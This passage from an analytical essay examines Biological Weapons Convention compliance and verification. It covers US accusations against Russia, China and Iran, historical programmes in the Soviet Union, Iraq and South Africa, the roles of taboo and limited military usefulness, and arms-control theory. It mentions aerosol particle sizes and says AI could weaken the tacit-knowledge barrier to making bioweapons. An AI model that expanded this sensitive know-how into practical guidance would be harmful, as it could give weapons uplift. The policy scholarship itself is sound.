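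The department raises two concerns about China. It believes that China had an offensive programme from the 1950s until at least the late 1980s, several years after joining the BWC in 1984, and it has no information showing that China ever destroyed what the programme made. It also says that Chinese military medical institutions do research on toxins with possible weapons uses. American defence officials raised some of this research with their Chinese counterparts in 2019. A former official told Stone that China replied with disinformation about American weapons programmes and broke off the talks. In 2020 Chinese officials alleged that the American army had released the virus that causes COVID-19.

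The finding on Iran is the most tentative. The department says Iran has not given up its intention to research biological weapons and could turn legitimate work into a weapons capability if its leaders ordered it to. But the department admits it does not know whether Iran's leaders have told anyone to keep that option open, and it has trouble telling Iran's permitted research from work the treaty forbids.

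Andrew Weber, who used to run American programmes for dismantling such weapons, told Stone that "there's no uncertainty" about Russia and North Korea, and that the public report reflects only a small part of the secret intelligence. He may well be right, but readers without a security clearance cannot check. American officials were also very confident about Iraq in 2003. Maria Zakharova, Russia's foreign ministry spokeswoman, dismissed the 2021 edition as "information noise" that lacked "any conclusive evidence", according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns*. She has an obvious interest in saying so, but it is hard to prove her wrong from the published material alone.

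The published text also says that Russia has never revealed any of its Defence Ministry sites in its yearly declarations, but by Leitenberg's account the first Soviet declaration, in 1987, listed five of the ministry's laboratories, including one at Zagorsk (now Sergiyev Posad). The department may have meant only Russia's own declarations since 1992, but it does not say so. The text also refers to China signing the treaty in 1972, when Beijing was denouncing it. These slips do not undermine the main findings, but they are a reason not to treat every sentence as carefully checked intelligence.

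The list of accused states also depends on what the US government chooses to publish. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that the biological section covered only Russia in 2018 and added profiles of other countries in 2019. Readers cannot tell whether American officials had learned something new that year or had decided to disclose more.

Journalists now do some of this monitoring. In September 2026, RFE/RL's *A Secluded Russian Island May Hold Bioweapons Secrets* described a scientific centre on a closed island and linked it to an institute accused of developing weapons for the Russian military. The Russian-language version, Radio Svoboda's *Биологи в военной форме. Кто изучает вирусы на секретном острове*, says the centre was built between 2021 and 2025 and is run by a military man. It attributes the claim about weapons work to Ukraine, which is at war with Russia.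 It is far easier for reporters to find out that a building exists and who runs it than to find out what its scientists are trying to make.

Russia has found support in Washington for its own accusations. Xinhua's *Russia says declassified U.S. documents support claims over Ukrainian biolabs* (2026) reports that Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, announced an investigation in May 2026 into past US funding of 120 foreign laboratories, more than 40 of them in Ukraine. The Russian Defence Ministry says that papers her office released in June prove that Ukraine broke the BWC. It says they include a map of Ukrainian laboratories that studied dangerous microbes. Like the microbe collections that Russia cited in 2022, such a map would not show a violation. But the episode makes it harder for other governments to treat American statements on biological weapons as the settled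 view of the US government.

### Would inspections have caught these programmes?

Iraq is the best test of inspection, because UNSCOM had far more power there than any treaty is likely to give inspectors. The country was defeated and under heavy sanctions, yet UNSCOM took four years to prove that Iraq had made biological agents, even though its inspectors had known about the main plant for almost all of that time. They finally succeeded by comparing Iraq's statements with sales records held abroad, which Iraqi officials could not alter, and pressing the officials on the discrepancies. The inspectors got the first admission before Hussein Kamel defected, so they deserve more credit than they usually get, although they did not find the weapons.

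Inspectors would have had a much harder time in the Soviet Union. Under the protocol that negotiators drafted in 2001, the host would have decided what visitors could see, and an investigation of an undeclared site would have needed a majority vote. Visitors to a Biopreparat institute would probably have found a large, well-guarded laboratory whose director had a civilian explanation for everything in it. The American and British team that visited in January 1991 learned more, partly because Pasechnik had already told their governments what to look for. Inspectors are much more useful after a defector has talked, though the two are often treated as alternatives.

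In the Soviet case, the Sverdlovsk outbreak is the strongest argument for inspections. The evidence was spread across the city, in families' memories of where the victims had been that Monday. A team that arrived in the spring of 1979 with the right to interview families and examine patients could probably have traced the outbreak to Compound 19 within weeks, instead of fifteen years later. This fits the American trials of the 1990s, in which only investigations of alleged use gave reliable answers. The Soviet government would still have had to admit the team and might have refused, but other governments could then have weighed that refusal against the Soviet claim that contaminated meat had caused the outbreak.

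Project Coast would have been the hardest to detect. A small private laboratory that works on animals has good reasons to keep dangerous microbes, and poisoning one person takes very little material. Random visits to declared sites would almost certainly have missed it.

Inspections can also do some good without catching anyone. Christopher Park, a recently retired State Department official, told Stone that inspections need not be perfect. "You just need them to raise the cost of cheating," he said. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biological weapons at George Mason University, said that a government that has to move or hide its material may ruin it, which would set the work back even if it later resumed. Visits may also calm a rival's fears. Alibek wrote that his tour of American sites in December 1991 convinced him that the United States had no biological weapons programme, after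 he had assumed for nearly two decades that it did. A visit in 1975 might have persuaded some of his colleagues, though probably not a general whose budget depended on the American threat.

If the BWC had included inspections from the start, the Soviet Union might have refused to sign it. Or it might have signed and kept a few closed military laboratories, but hesitated to add about fifty institutes and factories, because each would have needed a cover story that could convince foreign inspectors.

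## Is it the taboo or the weapons' limited usefulness that holds states back?

As far as outsiders can tell, most governments have never tried to make biological weapons. The Center for the Study of Weapons of Mass Destruction (2021), at the US National Defense University, knew of no public report that any country still had a large programme, and it knew of very little use of the weapons since 1945. One explanation is the taboo, and another is that the weapons are of little use to most states, in which case the BWC forbids something few governments want.

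An agreement without inspectors can work by strengthening the taboo if the taboo is what restrains governments. But if governments abstain because they have little use for the weapons, such an agreement will hold only for things they can do without. Both explanations may be partly right. The difficulty of making the weapons and the treaty itself may also have held states back.

| Explanation | What we should see if it is right |
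| --- | --- |
| Taboo | Governments turn down weapons they think would help them, and officials object on moral grounds in private as well as in public |
| Limited usefulness | Interest rises and falls with military need, and governments drop the weapons when they get something better |
| Difficulty | Governments try to make the weapons and fail, even with plenty of money |
| The treaty | States stop, or never start, because they joined, including some that wanted the weapons |

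### How many states have tried?

Open sources indicate that 23 states had, probably had or possibly had a biological weapons programme between 1915 and 2015. No programmes were active in 1920, and perhaps eight were in 1990. Carus (2017), in *A Short History of Biological Warfare*, writes that most known programmes since 1945 were small and had only crude ways of spreading the agents.

Any such total depends on how one treats accusations. The Arms Control Association's *Chemical and Biological Weapons Status at a Glance* includes both what governments have declared and what others allege about them. Poor Toulabi (2021), in *The Myth of the Poor Man's Atomic Bomb*, traced the allegations to their sources as far as he could. Many rested on the same few government statements, often American, which journalists and scholars had repeated until they looked like common knowledge. Libya, for years,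 was suspected of having a biological programme. After it agreed in 2003 to give up its chemical and nuclear programmes, British and American experts found that it had no biological programme.

Poor Toulabi's list has eleven states that had a biological weapons programme at some point between 1946 and 2010. He could not decide whether China had one. His dates make it possible to compare the years before and after the treaty took effect in 1975.

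| Year | Programmes active, on Poor Toulabi's dates |
| --- | --- |
| 1950 | 6: Britain, Canada, France, Israel, Soviet Union, United States |
| 1960 | 6: Canada, Egypt, France, Israel, Soviet Union, United States |
| 1975 | 5: Egypt, Iraq, Israel, North Korea, Soviet Union |
| 1990 | 6: Egypt, Iraq, Israel, North Korea, South Africa, Soviet Union |
| 2010 | 4: Egypt, Israel, North Korea, Russia |

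Some of these entries are judgements based on little evidence. The most recent row is the least reliable, since the Soviet programme stayed hidden for well over a decade. Even so, the number of programmes barely changed when the treaty entered into force. Britain, Canada, France and the United States had all ended their programmes by 1972, so the treaty cannot have forced them to stop.

New programmes became rarer after 1974. Five states had started one since 1946, and only three did so afterwards: Rhodesia (now Zimbabwe) in 1976, South Africa in 1981 and Iraq, at its second attempt, in 1985. Only South Africa was a full party to the BWC at the time. Rhodesia's white-minority government had no international recognition, and Iraq had signed but not ratified. Poor Toulabi records no new start after 1985, although the world had many more states by then. We would expect this decline if the treaty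 or the taboo worked, but the difference between five starts and three is too small to prove anything.

### Where the revulsion comes from

Leonard Cole, an American political scientist, traced the taboo to a very old aversion to poison, which appears in the laws and customs of many societies. He thought it might have biological as well as cultural roots. Catherine Jefferson also starts from older prohibitions on poison, but in her view gas and germs became taboo partly because diplomats and lawyers put them in a category that people already abhorred. Michelle Bentley, who has written about chemical weapons in Syria, focuses more on how politicians can invoke an existing taboo to justify what they already wanted to do. Russia's accusations about laboratories in Ukraine fit her account well.

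A more commonsense explanation is that biological weapons are crueller than others. Eukaryote Writes Blog's *The Germy Paradox* notes that neither scholars nor military planners seem to have compared the harms in much detail, and that a norm depends more on whether people believe these weapons are crueller than on whether they are. There is some reason to think that the weapons particularly threaten civilians. Japan used them extensively against Chinese civilians, and planners in later programmes considered cities and farming as targets.

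These accounts differ over how easily a taboo could weaken. An inherited disgust at poison would probably survive a few violations, while the other kind of taboo depends on treaties and on governments continuing to condemn the weapons. But all three accounts could be true even if the taboo restrains nobody who really wants the weapons.

### What would show the taboo at work?

People most often cite secrecy as evidence for the taboo, because governments have usually announced their nuclear weapons and gained prestige from them, but hidden their biological ones. Yet even a government that felt no shame about its biological weapons would keep them secret to preserve surprise. *Pathogens as Weapons* (Koblentz, 2003) calls surprise crucial to a biological attack, because an enemy who knows what is coming can prepare medical defences.

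Better evidence comes from governments that kept secrets from which they could expect no military benefit. In the 1960s, before any treaty banned possession, Canadian officials worried about the public reaction if people learned of Canada's involvement in offensive chemical and biological research. South Korea gave up its chemical weapons under international inspection, yet it has a confidentiality agreement under which the inspectorate refers to it only as "an unnamed state party". It had complied with the law but still did not want its name attached to the weapons. Both cases, which Poor Toulabi reports, suggest that governments fear disgrace.

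Denials are weaker evidence. When Russia or North Korea denies having a programme, it acknowledges that other states would condemn one, but the denial does not show that anyone in its own government feels restrained.

Renunciations should be more revealing, because a state gives something up, but the best-documented ones had practical motives, which counts against the taboo explanation. Britain dropped biological weapons in the 1950s and France did so in 1967, as their budgets and military priorities changed. Nixon's reasons in 1969 were also mainly strategic, although public opposition and the prospect of a treaty played a part. Canada stopped the same year. Its government was worried about the country's image, but Canada also had a nuclear-armed ally, and its research was so closely tied to the American programme that little of it could continue after the American decision.

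The strongest evidence of a taboo would be a government refusing to use a weapon it expected to work. Iraq did not use its biological bombs and warheads in the 1991 war, but fear of retaliation explains this at least as well as a taboo does. The coalition it faced included three nuclear powers, and Iraq did not use its chemical weapons against the coalition either.

Chemical and biological weapons share the revulsion at poison and the ban of 1925, but these did not stop states from using chemical weapons. Egypt used them in Yemen in the 1960s, Iraq used more than 101,000 chemical munitions between 1981 and 1991, and Syria's government used them in its civil war. Chemical weapons act quickly on a particular piece of ground, so a general can plan a battle around them. This military usefulness is the obvious explanation for why states have used them more than biological weapons, although the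 taboo on disease may also be stronger.

Some evidence suggests that leaders' values matter. In *Who Pursues the Bomb?*, Matsuura, Kubota and colleagues compared leaders between 1945 and 2000 and found that those who had studied in Western countries were generally less likely to pursue weapons of mass destruction. If leaders responded only to threats, where they went to university should make no difference. But leaders with Western degrees may have better relations with Western governments and so face fewer threats. The finding also covers nuclear and chemical weapons as well as biological ones.

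Survey experiments could separate the two motives more cleanly. In the best-known example, from 2013, Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans to choose between a nuclear and a conventional strike on a terrorist laboratory, and gave different groups different odds of success for each strike. Preference for the nuclear strike rose sharply as its advantage grew, which suggests that many respondents were weighing results rather than obeying a taboo. But the public may feel differently about biological weapons, and officials, not the public, decide whether to start a secret programme.

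### What the weapons are good for

Koblentz lists delayed effects among the main drawbacks of biological weapons. A soldier who inhales anthrax spores may fight on for days. Wind, humidity and sunlight also affect how far a cloud of microbes travels and how many survive, so a commander cannot be sure what an attack will do. The cloud may infect the attacker's own troops, and some agents contaminate the ground for a long time.

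These drawbacks matter greatly on a battlefield, but they do not make the weapons useless. Koblentz thinks an attacker could overcome most of them by choosing the agent, target, equipment and timing carefully. He cites an estimate by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment that less than 100 kilograms of anthrax spores, spread as an aerosol, could cause up to three million casualties. A 1969 United Nations study estimated that causing civilian casualties over a square kilometre would cost $2,000 with conventional weapons, $800 with nuclear weapons, $600 with chemical weapons and $1 with biological weapons. Koblentz notes that nobody knows how the study reached these figures. No army has tested such estimates in war, but they show why serious people did not dismiss the weapons.

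Biological weapons are much worse than nuclear weapons at deterring an attack, which is what most governments want from a weapon of mass destruction. To deter an enemy, a government has to convince it that retaliation would follow and do serious harm. It can't do this with biological weapons it keeps secret, but revealing them gives the enemy time to vaccinate its troops and stock up on antibiotics. By contrast, knowing about a nuclear warhead does little to protect a city from it.

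A state that already has nuclear weapons, or an ally with them, therefore has less reason to want biological ones. Britain, France and the United States fit this account. But South Africa had nuclear weapons for most of the 1980s while it ran its biological programme. It wanted poisons for assassinations and for fighting insurgents, and a nuclear bomb is no help with either. A delayed effect is an advantage in that kind of work, because the killer has gone by the time the victim falls ill days later, and a doctor may diagnose a natural disease.

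American interest in biological weapons also rose during the Korean War and again in the early 1960s, when officials were looking for ways to fight limited wars. If the government had thought the weapons unthinkable, it would not have returned to them each time the international situation worsened.

### Knowing how

Making a weapon that could kill thousands is much harder than growing a dangerous microbe. Technicians have to grow large batches without the microbe losing its potency, then turn the culture into particles of roughly 1 to 10 microns (thousandths of a millimetre), which stay in the air and lodge in the lungs. The microbes must also survive storage, the force of the spray or explosion, and exposure to the open air.

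Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) that many who try to make biological weapons fail for lack of *tacit knowledge*, the skill that people acquire by practice and cannot fully write down. A new laboratory can have the right strain, equipment and written procedure and still spend years getting the procedure to work. The skill belongs to teams as much as to individuals, so good management matters. Specialists in growing, drying and spraying microbes need to talk to one another, and secrecy tends to keep them apart. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but its attacks with anthrax and botulinum toxin in the early 1990s failed.

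Iraq's record supports her argument. Poor Toulabi notes that Iraq abandoned its first attempt in 1978 because of poor management and lack of progress. The second attempt employed about 100 people, only a quarter of them in research, production, testing or weapons work. They filled around 200 aerial bombs and 25 missile warheads, which were badly suited to spreading microbes. American intelligence estimated that this effort cost $100 million to $200 million.

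Koblentz puts the cost of a simple fermentation plant at about $10 million and notes that in 1999 a Pentagon agency built a small facility capable of producing biological agents for $1.6 million. These figures are compatible with the earlier account because they cover buildings and equipment, which Iraq could buy, and not a team with ten years' experience using fermenters, which it couldn't.

Technical difficulty alone does not explain why so many advanced countries abstain from biological weapons. Germany, Japan and South Korea have excellent microbiologists and could presumably solve the technical problems in time, as the United States and the Soviet Union did. Lack of skill probably matters more for poorer states and for groups like Aum Shinrikyo. The difficulty may still discourage a capable government from starting, if officials expect to wait years for an unreliable weapon.

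### What the statistics show

American officials warned throughout the 1980s that biological and chemical weapons were becoming the "poor man's atomic bomb", a cheap alternative for states that could not build nuclear weapons. Horowitz and Narang tested this idea in *Poor Man's Atomic Bomb?* (2014), using data on states' weapons programmes from 1945 to 2000. They counted 16 states that had pursued biological weapons and 11 that had possessed them.

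Horowitz and Narang used a hazard model, which estimates the chance that a country without a programme will start one in a given year. The model gives a ratio for each characteristic of a country. A ratio of 1 means that the characteristic makes no difference, and 0.5 means that countries with it are half as likely to start. For states that already had nuclear weapons, the ratio for starting to pursue biological weapons was close to zero. Horowitz and Narang concluded that nuclear weapons satisfied the demand for cheaper kinds of weapon.

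Poor Toulabi found a simpler explanation in Horowitz and Narang's own coding, in which five of the nine nuclear states already had biological weapons when they acquired nuclear ones. The model had dropped those five from the group at risk of acquiring biological weapons because they already had them. He also found that the data file behind the published results differed from the published tables, with the programmes of seven countries missing.

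He then ran the same models with his own list of programmes. Having nuclear weapons no longer made a statistically significant difference to whether a state pursued biological ones, and national wealth had no substantial effect. Three of his results bear on the rival explanations:

| Characteristic | Ratio for starting to pursue biological weapons | What it might mean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Has a nuclear-armed ally | 0.41 | Protection reduces the need for the weapons |
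| Belongs to the BWC | 0.21 | The treaty restrains members, or states with no interest join |
| Share of the world's states in the BWC | 0.49, not statistically significant | No clear sign that a spreading norm restrains everyone |

The last row is the closest to a direct test of a worldwide norm. Horowitz and Narang reported a significant effect there, but it disappeared when Poor Toulabi reran their model with the data from their own tables.

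All these numbers are uncertain. The full model covers 164 countries and nearly 6,000 combinations of country and year, but Poor Toulabi lists only seven times since 1946 that a state began pursuing biological weapons, so reclassifying one country could noticeably change a ratio. Both lists also depend on what outsiders have discovered. Horowitz and Narang gave priority to American government data, and their list of biological programmes left out Israel, a close American ally.

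Poor Toulabi also looked for combinations of circumstances that preceded each decision. In five of the seven cases, the state had a long-standing rival with biological weapons and little unrest at home. The other two states, Rhodesia and South Africa, were fighting opponents inside their own borders. In retrospect, then, the most common route into a programme seems to have begun with a rival that had one. This pattern favours military need over the other explanations. It also suggests that doubts about a rival's compliance are themselves dangerous, since a government may start a programme because it wrongly believes that its rival has one.

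### Why the treaty's own effect is hard to isolate

Poor Toulabi estimates that members of the BWC were about a fifth as likely as non-members to start pursuing biological weapons (a ratio of 0.21). Governments chose whether to join, so the difference may partly reflect that states with little interest in these weapons were more likely to become members.

Suppose that 90 out of 100 states have no interest in biological weapons, and that all 90 sign a ban. The other ten want the weapons and run programmes. Five of them sign the ban and cheat, and five stay out. Programmes would then exist in 5 of the 95 members, or about 5%, and in all five non-members. Membership would seem to make an enormous difference, although the ban had not changed any government's behaviour.

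Statisticians call this *selection*. Researchers can reduce it by comparing states that are alike in wealth, alliances and other measurable ways, as in Poor Toulabi's model. But they cannot measure how much a government secretly wanted the weapons, which matters most here. Timing is also a problem, because no state could join the convention before 1972 and every programme started earlier therefore counts as one started by a non-member. This can make membership look effective even if programmes became rarer later for other reasons.

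Comparing members with non-members can also make the treaty look less effective than it is. If the BWC strengthened a norm that restrained everyone, non-members would have behaved better too, and the gap between the groups would shrink. Almost every state now belongs, so few non-members remain to compare.

Individual cases provide limited evidence. Poor Toulabi concludes that the BWC did not directly cause any state to give up biological weapons when it was adopted or took effect, though he finds it plausible that it discouraged others from starting weapons programs. By contrast, China, India, South Korea and the United States, among others, gave up their chemical weapons as they joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. That treaty has inspectors, so a government could expect some assurance that its rivals were disarming too. But it also arrived after the Cold War, when large chemical arsenals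 had lost much of their purpose, so inspections may not be the only reason these states disarmed.

South Africa is the best case for the claim that the BWC influenced a state that wanted biological weapons. Membership did not stop it from starting Project Coast. In the early 1990s, however, civilian officials gained more control over the military's secret projects, while the United States and its allies pressed for answers. Poor Toulabi thinks these two changes allowed President de Klerk's office and the foreign ministry to bring the country back into compliance. The treaty gave those officials a legal obligation to cite. But the government was also about to hand over power, and it did not want its successors to inherit the weapons.

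### The Soviet test

The Soviet Union, which ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, is the hardest case for the view that the taboo restrains states. Its officials knew that the world would condemn the programme, so they continued it in secret.

A defender of the taboo could reply that it still affected the people involved, since the KGB's briefings about American cheating may mean that some scientists needed a justification. But a government would also give such briefings to people who feared an American attack. And although the Soviet Union never used the weapons against the West, the two never went to war, so its restraint was not tested.

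The taboo may have helped the programme survive. Koblentz argues that the intense secrecy around biological weapons makes it harder for civilian leaders to control them. When possessing the weapons is disgraceful, fewer people can know about them, and those left out include finance officials and rival commanders who might have asked whether the programme was worth its cost. A review like the American one of 1969 is also harder to hold when the programme itself is illegal.

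The Soviet case is also hard to explain by usefulness, since the Soviet Union had nuclear weapons too. But a government can want a weapon that does little for the country if the programme does a lot for the people who run it, as the Soviet one did.

The evidence suggests that the weapons' limited usefulness explains more than the taboo does about which states abstain. Most have no enemy against whom biological weapons would help, and many have an ally or another weapon that protects them better. The taboo is more visible in how states behave once they have the weapons. They hide them, deny having them and gain no prestige from them. The taboo probably also deters governments that are only mildly interested, because they would risk disgrace for a doubtful benefit. But governments that never start a programme seldom record why, so nobody can say how many it has deterred.

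### Could biology and AI change the calculation?

The weapons' limited usefulness depends partly on technology, so it may not last. Genetic engineering could give an attacker agents that resist existing drugs. Faster vaccine development could protect the attacker's own troops, and better weather models could make it easier to predict where a cloud of microbes would drift. Some of the same advances help the defender. When Koblentz was writing in 2003, developing a vaccine typically took eight to ten years, while turning a microbe into a weapon took two or three. He thought it was unclear which side biotechnology would favour. During the COVID-19 pandemic, vaccine makers showed that they can develop a vaccine in under a year, at least against some viruses.

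AI most directly affects the shortage of skill. Much of what Ben Ouagrham-Gormley calls tacit knowledge is working out why an experiment failed and what to try next, and a beginner used to need an experienced colleague for that. An AI system trained on a large scientific literature can give some of this advice, and automated laboratories can do some of the manual work. Neither replaces a whole organisation, and drying, milling and testing an agent still require physical practice. But if a lack of expertise has been holding back small states and private groups, that is the barrier AI weakens first.

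Technology does less to change the strategic reasons for abstaining. A more reliable biological weapon would still lose much of its effect once the enemy knew about it, so it would remain a poor deterrent, and states with nuclear protection would still have it. The governments most likely to reconsider are those without such protection and those that want to attack without being identified. Better biology would remove some of their practical objections, so their restraint would depend more on the taboo and on their fear of being caught.

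## When can an agreement hold if cheating is hard to detect?

The United States and the Soviet Union both signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors, but only the Soviet Union then built a large weapons programme. Whether another treaty without reliable checks would hold depends on why the two countries acted differently. Political scientists have studied that question across many kinds of weapon, and a simple model can combine their arguments.

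### Inspections that reveal too much

Two rival states can usually save money by agreeing to limit their weapons, yet they seldom do. A state could prove its compliance by letting its rival look everywhere, but Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states refuse because the same access reveals their weaknesses. An inspector who checks a base for banned weapons also learns how well the base is defended. Coe and Vaynman therefore think the fear of secret cheating only partly explains why these agreements are rare.

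In their model, one state can work on a banned weapon in secret, and the other can respond with sanctions, an attack or weapons of its own. An agreement without inspections, which they call a *closed deal*, depends on what the second state's spies and satellites can find. It holds if the chance that the secret work is discovered, multiplied by the benefits the cheat would then lose, is at least as large as what the cheat expects to gain from the weapon after paying for it. Monitoring therefore has to be much better for a state that could build a decisive weapon quickly than for one that would gain little from cheating.

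If spying does not detect cheating well enough, the two states need an *open deal*, with inspections. The inspectors must see enough to deter cheating, but not so much that their own government would rather exploit what they learn than keep the agreement. Sometimes no level of access meets both conditions, so the states cannot reach a deal.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspections, because a battleship took years to build and the British Admiralty expected to hear of a new one "from one source or another". Armies and air forces were harder to watch, since a factory that made airliners could soon make bombers. France wanted inspections, but Britain refused because inspectors would have discovered how far its military stocks had run down. The governments never agreed on limits for armies or air forces.

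Negotiators can sometimes limit the secrets that inspections reveal. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections for a ban on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, then concluded that it could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. The INF Treaty, the ban that the two governments signed in 1987, gave inspectors narrower access. At one factory, inspectors could use a sensor to check whether a missile leaving the gate was of a banned type without learning the design of the permitted ones.

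Coe and Vaynman also draw on research by Koblentz to explain why Iraq obstructed UN inspectors after it had given up its weapons. The office that had concealed the weapons programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to overthrow, and the CIA had already infiltrated inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. If Coe and Vaynman are right, a state with nothing illegal to hide may have good reasons to refuse inspectors, so a refusal is weaker evidence of cheating than it seems.

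The American objections of 2001 fit this argument well, since Washington feared exposing its biodefence secrets and its companies' methods. The original BWC fits less well. Coe and Vaynman exclude states that would not build the weapon even without an agreement, reasoning that no agreement is then needed. The United States was such a state in 1972, so their model does not cover its reason for signing, which was to bind others. Coe and Vaynman also count an agreement as a deal only if nobody arms, so by their definition the superpowers never had a working deal on biological weapons.

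### Which technologies are hardest to limit?

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) uses two variables to identify which technologies make the conflict between openness and security worst. *Distinguishability* is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. A battleship has armour and heavy guns that a cargo ship lacks, but a fermenter looks much the same whether it is making vaccine or a weapon. *Integration* is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. If it is widely used in both, inspectors checking one use will also see many others, along with trade secrets and unrelated military equipment.

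Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry them. Some changed category over time.

| | Narrow use | Widespread use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Easy to tell apart** | Few obstacles to agreement: long-range missiles since 1970, satellites before 1970 | Inspections risk exposing secrets, but spying or limited access may be enough: warships, aircraft, artillery |
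| **Hard to tell apart** | States need close inspections but can usually tolerate them: nuclear fuel production, chemical weapons | A "dead zone" where agreements rarely emerge: biotechnology since 1953, cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, satellites since 1970 |

A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so satellite photographs are not enough to tell which it is doing. But nuclear plants are not closely integrated with most other military and economic activity, so an inspector who visits one learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft. Most governments have therefore been willing to let inspectors in.

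Space weapons became harder to limit by treaty between the 1960s and the late 1970s. In the 1960s, American intelligence agencies were confident they could recognise a Soviet nuclear weapon in orbit, and the superpowers banned such weapons in 1967 without inspections. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Both countries had also come to rely much more on satellites, and three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed.

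The two theories differ on why the superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but limited missiles in 1972 without inspections. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites. Vaynman and Volpe point out that missiles had become easier to recognise, because the Soviet Union had moved them into underground silos while it still launched its space rockets from large open sites. Both changes probably helped, since sharper photographs are of little use if missiles and space rockets look the same.

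The BWC is the only agreement Vaynman and Volpe found in the dead zone. They count it as support for their theory because its verification problems left it badly flawed. That makes the theory hard to refute in this zone, since having no treaty and having a weak one both count as support. A safer, narrower conclusion is that states are unlikely to agree on a *verified* ban on such a technology, but may accept an unverified one if they don't much want the weapon. Vaynman and Volpe deliberately leave out how much states want it, to isolate the effect of the technology.

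They also suggest limiting what states do with technologies in the dead zone instead of what they possess. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 did this by banning the use of gas and germs in war. Other states are more likely to notice an attack with these weapons than a hidden stockpile, but they find out only after the attack.

### Who decides whether verification is adequate?

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Earthquake sensors could not always distinguish underground explosions from earthquakes, so the two sides discussed visits to suspicious sites. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three visits a year, and the United States wanted seven. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that each number was a government's judgement about how much doubt it could accept, not a scientist's calculation. The treaty they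 signed that year did not ban underground tests.

Daley, who applies this history to AI, draws on Nancy Gallagher, a political scientist who wrote a history of the politics of nuclear verification. She found that technical evidence does not settle whether verification is "adequate". Experts can estimate how small an explosion a sensor will detect, or how often it will raise a false alarm, but politicians decide which risks to accept. Opponents of a test ban warned that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. This was possible, but how much it mattered depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and engineering, and each side chose the assumptions that supported its position.

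The American standard that Zelicoff described, an even chance of catching a violation in time, was a judgement of this kind. A government that expected little harm from a violation could reasonably accept a 20% chance, and one that feared a catastrophe might demand 95%. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda with James McKeon, 2026) goes further and calls politics, rather than technology, the main obstacle to strong nuclear verification. But politics cannot make a sensor detect more than it is able to, so Gallagher's finding applies only to the doubt that the technology leaves.

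### Do treaties hold because they require so little?

States seem to keep most of their treaties, though few treaties have strong penalties. This does not necessarily show that penalties matter little, because governments choose which treaties to sign and may avoid the ones they would be tempted to break. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, compare drawing that conclusion with judging school orchestras by their mistakes. An orchestra that has lost most of its rehearsals may make no more mistakes than before, because it has switched to easier music.

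Downs and colleagues look at a treaty's *depth*, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done anyway. In their example, two countries with tariffs of 100% agree to reduce them. The threat of returning to high tariffs for two periods is enough to deter cheating on a cut of 5%. No threat, even one never to cooperate again, can deter cheating on a cut of more than about 37%, because the temptation to cheat rises faster than the benefits of the deal as the cut gets larger.

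Downs and colleagues find the same pattern in arms control. The first American–Soviet agreement on strategic missiles, in 1972, froze the number of land-based launchers at roughly what the two countries had or were already building. Its successor allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50–70%. They concede that the INF Treaty and later agreements made deep cuts without enforcement provisions, but they doubt that these are fair tests, since the Soviet system was breaking up.

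They contrast these with the warship treaty of 1922, which they describe as unusually ambitious and unusually prone to violations. The treaty let navies convert battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons, but two American conversions came closer to 36,000. Coe and Vaynman call the treaty a success because it restrained spending on large warships for more than a decade. Both judgements can be right, because a navy could hide a few thousand tons of extra steel far more easily than another battleship.

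The BWC was shallow for the United States and the many other countries that did not want biological weapons. It required almost no change from them, and it held. It would have required an enormous change from the Soviet Union, where it failed. Downs and colleagues would predict this pattern.

They were criticising what they called the managerial school. In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) had argued that nobody can measure how often states in general keep their agreements, and that it is more useful to start by assuming they mean to. Officials have little time to keep reconsidering whether to comply with each treaty, so they normally follow the rules. Negotiators also shape a treaty around their governments' interests, and most governments accept that they ought to keep their word. When a state does fall short, the usual reasons are vague wording, weak administration or changed circumstances,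 so help and discussion work better than punishment.

Chayes and Chayes could reply to the charge of shallowness that a treaty changes what an action means. In their example, if no treaty had banned missile defences, the United States would have answered a new Soviet system with some limited military or political move. Building the same system in breach of a treaty would have damaged the whole relationship between the two countries. On this view, signing a treaty means that a banned act has worse consequences for the state that commits it, even if the text contains no penalty.

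Both approaches explain part of the BWC's record. Missing yearly declarations are mostly a managerial problem, but vague wording and poor administration did not cause the Soviet programme. The broken promise did not damage Moscow's relations with Western governments in every area, since they protested in private and continued to work with it on other matters. Chayes and Chayes do not claim that deliberate violations never happen, but when the weapon is dangerous, a single deliberate violation may matter more than many missed declarations.

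### A two-state model

The following model is illustrative, and its numbers are invented. Two states have agreed to ban a weapon, and each must decide whether to comply without knowing what the other is doing. If both comply, each scores 0. The other quantities are:

- **G**, the gain from cheating while the rival complies;
- **S**, the loss from complying while the rival cheats;
- **D**, the loss to each state if both cheat;
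- **F**, the penalty for a cheat if caught;
- **p**, the chance of being caught;
- **q**, the chance, in the state's own estimate, that its rival is cheating.

A state that complies loses S if its rival is cheating, so on average it expects −qS. A state that cheats gains G if the rival complies and loses D if the rival cheats too. It also pays F if caught, and it expects (1 − q)G − qD − pF. Complying is therefore the best choice when

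**pF ≥ (1 − q)G + q(S − D)**

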